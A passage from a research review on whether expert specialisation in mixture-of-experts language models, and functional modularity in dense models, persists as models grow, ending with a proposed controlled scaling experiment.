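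### What theory predicts for each kind of scaling

Larger experts have more neurons, so fewer features should have to share each neuron, and superposition should fall. But a larger expert can also hold more features in total, so its neurons could become easier to interpret while the description of the whole expert gets longer.

Adding experts gives each one a smaller share of the work. With an even load, each of OLMoE's 64 experts gets 1.6 per cent of a layer's assignments, and each of 896 experts would get 0.11 per cent. A topic that fills a thousandth of the text could then have its own expert. But a layer with more experts also has more room for duplicates, and removing one of two duplicates has little effect. In experiments by Mittal and colleagues, where the rules were known, modules also matched rules less well as the numbers of modules and rules grew.

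With sparser routing, each expert processes less of the text, which should make its neurons cleaner. The trend Herbst and colleagues found across six models is consistent with this. But each active expert also has to do more for its tokens. When 16 experts run on a token, one can supply grammar and another medical vocabulary, whereas a single active expert has to supply both.

More training data brings in rare features, which have to fit into the same number of neurons, so superposition should increase. A different theory still gives a reason to expect modules. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) analyses how many examples a network needs to learn a task whose input has m independent dimensions. For an undivided network, the number grows exponentially with m. The number doesn't depend on m if the task is a sum of smaller tasks that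 each depend on only a few dimensions, and the network has a matching module for each.

The saving would make modules useful, but training may not find them. Boopathy and colleagues note that a modular architecture is not enough by itself, and they had to develop a special learning rule to align modules with the parts of a task. In their theory, each module also receives only limited information about the input, whereas every expert in an ordinary MoE layer receives the whole hidden state.

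A list of the experts that ran becomes less informative as an answer gets longer. If each token picked 16 of a layer's 896 experts independently and evenly, about a sixth of the experts would still be unused after 100 tokens, but only about one in 8,000 after 500. Real routing repeats experts more than this, but the list still becomes less informative with length. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also found that routing on a prompt did not reliably predict routing on the answer, so a description based on prompts may fail on long outputs even if the model hasn't changed.

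### Word senses in six models

The best-known support for the claim that specialisation grows with size comes from a study of word senses. In *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested whether a router treats a word differently when its meaning changes. They used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in a sentence about camping gear and in one about sound carrying over water. For each pair, they prompted the model to define the word in each context and counted how many experts the router selected both times.

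Models with different numbers of experts have different overlaps by chance, so they corrected for this:

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Here o is the number of shared experts, k is the number active and N is the total. A score of 1 means identical routing, and 0 means the overlap expected from random choice. DeepSeek-R1 activates 8 of its 256 routed experts, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.25 experts. If two uses of a word share five experts, the score is 4.75/7.75, or 0.61.

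In all six models, the overlap was significantly higher when the word kept its meaning. A second test kept the sentence fixed and replaced one word, for example "glorious" with either "splendid" or "notable". Again, all six models routed the closer synonym more like the original word. The difference was largest in the middle layers.

The first version of Olson and colleagues' paper, from February 2025, concentrated on DeepSeek-R1, and its title included the claim that semantic specialisation "appears with scale". By May, the study covered three model families and they had removed the claim about scale from the title. They published the paper under the new title in November. The text still includes a weaker version of the claim, that larger models generally show a stronger effect.

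| Model | Total parameters | Routed experts | Active routed experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 billion | 64 | 6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7 billion | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 109 billion | 16 | 1 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 141 billion | 8 | 2 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 400 billion | 128 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 256 | 8 |

The later results don't support the original title's claim that semantic routing appears with scale, because the smallest model already has it. Both Mixtral models show the effect with only eight experts, which counts against Olson and colleagues' suggestion that earlier studies missed it because their models had only 8 to 32. Llama-4-Scout is an exception to the trend, with a pronounced effect despite its moderate size.

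The differences are also small, at a few hundredths on the corrected scale. For DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.05 amounts to 0.4 of an expert out of eight. The differences are evidence that routing depends on meaning, but they don't suggest that the two senses of a word go to separate sets of experts.

Even a reliable increase would have two possible explanations. Larger models may have routers that respond more to meaning, or their hidden states may separate word senses better before the router acts. If Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick are right about routing and geometry, the second is enough to explain the increase. The test also measures only routing, not whether the experts of a larger model are easier to describe or whether removing them has more selective effects.

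### Predicting large models from small ones

Training large models to study their routing is expensive, so it would help if small ones predicted the results. Falke and colleagues built their testbed for this purpose. Because its text comes in eight languages, they can measure specialisation directly, with a score called routing purity:

purity = (1/E) Σ maxₐ s(i, d)

E is the number of experts, s(i, d) is the share of expert i's tokens that come from language d, and the maximum is taken over languages. If one expert receives only Thai and another receives equal amounts of Thai and Hindi, the average is 0.75. An expert with no preference among eight equally common languages scores 0.125. The score leaves out tokens such as digits, which belong to no one language.

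In 98 versions of a model with 270 million parameters and one MoE layer, trained with different ways of balancing the load across experts, the amount of text over which the load had to be even mattered most. Experts could be both specialised and evenly used when that text covered up to 64 sequences, but not when it covered only one. The choice between four balancing methods made little difference. Limiting how many tokens an expert could accept, and skipping the rest, prevented specialisation and cancelled the benefit.

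Falke and colleagues then checked the main result in a model 35 times larger, with 9.6 billion parameters. They trained three versions, which balanced the load over 4, 16 and 64 sequences respectively. The experts were equally well used in all three, but prediction error fell as the number of sequences rose, especially on scientific papers and mathematics.

The small models correctly predicted which training setting would work better in the larger model. It is unclear whether they also predicted how specialised its experts would be, because Falke and colleagues measured only prediction error and expert use at that size. The larger model trained on ordinary mixed text, which has no agreed division into domains for calculating purity. Falke and colleagues infer better specialisation from the lower error, but this inference is uncertain because when they trained the 98 small models on the same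 mixed text, prediction error did not track the specialisation measured in the testbed.

The two models also differed in much more than size. The larger one had 18 layers instead of one, 128 experts in each MoE layer instead of 32, and about 190 times as much training text. It is encouraging that a rule about load balancing held across so many changes at once, but the comparison doesn't help establish which of them affects specialisation.

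### Separate functions in dense models

If functions separate as models grow, a modular architecture may not be the reason. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for functional groups of neurons in six dense models, which have no experts. They used 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning.

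Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". To find the neurons that matter, they gave each neuron a score:

score = (z − z′) × g

Here z and z′ are the neuron's activations on the two problems, and g is how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to a small change in that activation. A neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the problems and affects the answer. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons with positive scores, which gave 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per model.

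The Jaccard overlap averaged 12.6 per cent for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for pairs in different domains. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, that is about 450 shared neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains.

They also tested the groups causally. They took the neurons selected for one task, ran the model on a different task, and gave those neurons the activations they would have had on the altered problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.5 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.7 points when they were not. The table gives the ratio of the same-domain drop to the cross-domain drop for each model.

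| Model | Parameters | Overlap ratio | Accuracy-loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| OLMo-2 | 32 billion | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Mistral Large | 123 billion | 4.3 | 8.5 |

The separation between functions doesn't grow steadily with model size. The two Qwen2.5 models make the cleanest comparison because they belong to the same generation of one family, and both ratios are slightly lower in the larger model. Functions stay about equally separate over a fivefold range of sizes, which supports the idea that modularity survives scaling, but not that scaling increases it.

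Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Language was separate from the other domains, but the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separate from each other. GPT-2 can't do most of the reasoning tasks, so they conclude that the division depends on a model's ability to solve the problems. But GPT-2 is also much older and had different training, and they tested no model between 124 million and 24 billion parameters.

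These results weaken the case for modular architecture, because a dense model already has much of the functional separation that experts were supposed to provide. Experts add boundaries that engineers know in advance, but Zhou and colleagues found that functional groups of neurons in MoE models cross those boundaries. Han and colleagues did not test an MoE model, so experts may still make the separation stronger.

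The separation in dense models is concentrated in the few neurons with the highest scores. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5 per cent instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the overlap ratio fell from 4.3 to 1.4, although part of that fall is unavoidable with larger sets. Replacing activations with misleading ones also disrupts a model more than setting them to zero. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, setting the selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 0.6 to 0.7 points on tasks in other domains. The effect was still selective, but the model relied on much more than these neurons.

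### How experts change during training

Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, let researchers study the effect of more data while everything else stays fixed. OLMoE's developers published 244 of them.

Zhou and colleagues used OLMoE's checkpoints to track how important each neuron was for each kind of text. After 20 billion tokens, two samples of the same kind of text already shared far more of their important neurons than two samples of different kinds did, and this remained true for the rest of training.

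The ranking of OLMoE's neurons by importance changed during training. The typical correlation between one checkpoint's ranking and the next was 0.94, where 1 means no change, but between the first and last checkpoints it was only 0.34. The ranking of whole experts was steadier, with a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring checkpoints. In many cases the neurons changed places even though at most 5 per cent of the routing load had moved between experts. A second model, OpenMoE, showed the same pattern.

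An expert can therefore look stable while the neurons that matter inside it change, so a label written early in training may no longer fit at the end. The correlations don't prove that the label stops fitting, because a neuron can become more important while still doing the same thing.

Later training changes much less. Zhou and colleagues found that the first round of fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, changed neuron rankings moderately, with a correlation of 0.97 between the rankings before and after for OLMoE and 0.85 for another model, Instella. Later stages hardly changed the rankings, so someone who labels a model after its first fine-tuning probably won't have to start again.

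*Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reaches a more negative conclusion, that experts in OLMoE never specialise in moral content. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on each expert's output to tell morally relevant sentences from neutral ones, using 11 checkpoints that covered 20 billion to 5 trillion training tokens. The probes were accurate for nearly every expert at every checkpoint, and the five experts with the most accurate probes changed almost at random from one checkpoint to the next.

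The method could hardly have produced any other result. It bypassed the router and gave every expert the same input, the average hidden state of the sentence. If that input is enough to tell whether the sentence is about morality, most experts will pass the information on, and experts with random parameters might too. The Gini coefficient, used to measure concentration, is also insensitive here. It stayed below 0.02 at the layer where the probes did best, but it would have been only 0.17 if the probes had been perfect for half of the experts and no better than chance for the rest.

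The study's check on the router is more useful. No expert's average routing probability differed by more than 1.8 percentage points between moral and neutral sentences. OLMoE's router therefore responds little to moral content, which is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that neurons are organised by broader kinds of text, such as code and medicine.

*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* measures specialisation with sparse autoencoder features. It reports that specialisation both rises and falls during training, rather than steadily increasing as models get better at predicting text. If so, the final checkpoint is not necessarily the most interpretable, and models that predict text better are not necessarily more modular.

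### The size of the job in 2026

The newest open models have many more experts than the ones researchers have examined closely. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, all but one of which have 896 experts each. The router picks 16 of them for each token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* also lists two shared experts per layer. The table compares K3 with its predecessor, K2 (AgentWiki's *Moonshot Kimi K2*), Qwen3.8 (Forkast), and OLMoE. The Qwen3.8 total assumes that all of its layers have experts.

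| Model | MoE layers | Active / routed experts per layer | Routing sparsity | Routed experts in all | Possible selections per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 8/64 | 0.125 | 1,024 | 4.4 × 10⁹ |
| Kimi K2 | 60 | 8/384 | 0.021 | 23,040 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Qwen3.8 | 92 | 10/512 | 0.020 | 47,104 | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 16/896 | 0.018 | 82,432 | 7.2 × 10³³ |

From K2 to K3, the number of experts more than tripled while routing sparsity barely changed. Evidence about adding experts is therefore more relevant to this change than evidence about sparser routing.

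Labelling K3's experts would be a large but feasible job. Herbst and colleagues labelled about 1,100 experts automatically, and K3 has 75 times as many. Checking each label for a minute would take one person about eight months of full-time work. But each label would have to cover a lot, because each expert has 3,072 neurons and about 33 million parameters. That is more parameters than in the whole model from which Cloud and colleagues tried to remove stories about forests.

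Combinations of experts are a harder problem because the number of possible selections across all 92 layers has more than 3,100 digits. Following only the top-ranked expert in each layer, as Ye and colleagues did for nine layers of a smaller model, still leaves about 10²⁷² possible paths.

These numbers overstate the difficulty in one respect. Within a layer, the outputs of the chosen experts are added together, so someone who knew exactly what each expert writes would not need a separate explanation for each of the 7.2 × 10³³ selections. The difficulty comes from later layers, which respond to the sum. An expert in layer 60 may behave differently depending on what experts in the previous 59 layers wrote, and a list of separate labels doesn't describe that. Counting selections can't show how much these interactions matter, or whether they matter more in deeper models.

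### The largest tests so far

Most designs that aim for readable or removable modules exist only at small sizes. In the table, parameter counts are totals unless stated otherwise.

| Design | Largest version tested | What researchers measured at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Toy models with experts | 100 features, 10 experts | Superposition |
| Single-neuron experts with geometric routing | About 80 million | Labels and causal effects |
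| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | Circuits |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million | Removal of a subject |
| MoE-X | Comparable to GPT-2 Medium | Labels for neurons |
| Gradient routing | 700 million | Removal of a subject |
| Mixture of Decoders | 3 billion, with one layer replaced | Accuracy of the replacement |
| MiCRo | 3-billion-parameter base model | Performance and routing |
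| Monet | 4.1 billion | Performance, with hand-picked examples (removal only at 1.4 billion) |
| ModuleFormer | 8 billion | Performance (pruning only at 4 billion) |
| EMO | 14 billion | Expert subsets and routing, but not single experts |
| CORTEX | 32 billion | Performance |
| FlexOlmo | 37 billion | Performance and removal of one expert |

The designs that go furthest towards one concept per part are among the smaller models. In the larger models, researchers mostly measured performance or the behaviour of large groups of experts. Wang and colleagues went further than most with EMO, but Kimi K3 has 200 times as many parameters as EMO. Codebook Features is a design that rebuilds each hidden state from a few entries in a learned list. Gao, Meng and colleagues note that its results also come from relatively small models and that its behaviour at larger sizes is unknown.

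Researchers have tested ordinary MoE models at larger sizes, but they ran the most demanding tests on the smaller models. Kleinegger and Alistarh ran subsets of experts in a model with 749 billion parameters, Olson and colleagues measured routing in one with 671 billion, and Salomone and colleagues removed groups of experts from one with 218 billion. Herbst and colleagues labelled individual experts in models with up to about 30 billion parameters. Routing has therefore been studied in much larger models than the accuracy of expert descriptions has.

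### Why different families don't make a scaling test

Comparing published models would be easier, but models from different developers differ in many ways besides size. If a researcher measured specialisation in six such models of different sizes and drew a line through the results, the trend might have nothing to do with size.

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs (2026)* illustrates how large such differences can be. It measured how a Nemotron base model and a Qwen base model route Hebrew and English. An expert counted as language-specific if its average routing weight differed between the languages by more than a set threshold. By this measure, 27 per cent of the experts in the Nemotron model were language-specific, compared with 56 per cent in the Qwen model. If a scaling study had used these two as its small and large models, specialisation would have appeared to roughly double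 with scale.

The study also averaged together experts that have the same number in different layers, even though they are unconnected. This probably hides some specialisation in both models. It may hide more in one than the other, so the measure can show a difference between model families even when the models are equally specialised.

Comparing models from a single family is better, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of scale. In Olson and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 has 43 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but it also has four times as many routed experts, sparser routing and extra reasoning training. Olson and colleagues also had to give it a different prompt. The two Llama-4 models differ in their number of experts as well as their size. Only the Mixtral pair keeps the total and active numbers of experts the same, and two models can't establish a trend. Olson and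 colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

### A test that would answer the question

A proper scaling test would use one training recipe and change one thing at a time. Adding experts makes routing sparser unless the number of active experts rises in proportion.

The following design starts from a model like OLMoE, with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active, and 1,024 neurons per expert. The basic version trains on 100 billion tokens.

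| What changes | Active / total experts | Neurons per expert | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of experts | 8/64 | 512, 1,024, 2,048 | 100 billion |
| Number of experts | 4/32, 8/64, 16/128 | 1,024 | 100 billion |
| Routing sparsity | 16/64, 8/64, 4/64 | 1,024 | 100 billion |
| Amount of data | 8/64 | 1,024 | 25, 100, 400 billion |

The basic version appears in every row, so there are nine different set-ups. Each needs a learned router and two null partitions (a frozen random router and a hash router), all trained with three seeds. The resulting 81 training runs would take roughly twice as much computation as OLMoE, which trained on about 5 trillion tokens. A well-funded laboratory could easily afford this. Researchers can test the effect of output length without extra training by repeating the measurements at different points in long answers.

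Every model should then face the same three tests:

1. To see whether the same kind of module appears, match each expert to its closest counterpart in models trained with other seeds, and compare the match with the one found under the null partitions.
2. To see whether descriptions stay accurate, label a random sample of the same number of experts in each model, and score the labels on passages from the whole range of each expert's activity. Sampling equal numbers prevents models with more experts from benefiting from a larger search.
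3. To see whether removal stays selective, remove experts that handle a fixed share of a subject's tokens. Compare the damage to that subject with the damage to others, and with the effect of removing equally busy experts chosen at random.

Tests of whether modularity survives scaling have to use tasks that even the smallest model can do. If a model fails at physical reasoning, as GPT-2 does, researchers can't tell whether it has a separate module for it, and a larger model would seem to become modular only because it had learned to do the task.

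The strength of an intervention also has to be set for each model. Reblitz-Richardson found that the feed-forward output varied 74 times less in OLMoE than in a dense model of similar active size, so the same amount of noise did far more damage to the MoE. If outputs also differ in scale between small and large experts, an intervention of fixed strength would make one model look more fragile even if its modules were just as selective.

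Modularity would survive a given kind of scaling if the advantage over the null partitions stayed level or grew in all three tests. If routing stayed specialised while labels became less accurate, larger models would keep their modules, but people would understand those modules less well. A fourfold range can reveal the direction of such a trend, but it is far smaller than the gap between OLMoE and K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters. The final step would be to predict the results for one much larger model from the same recipe, then train it and check the prediction.
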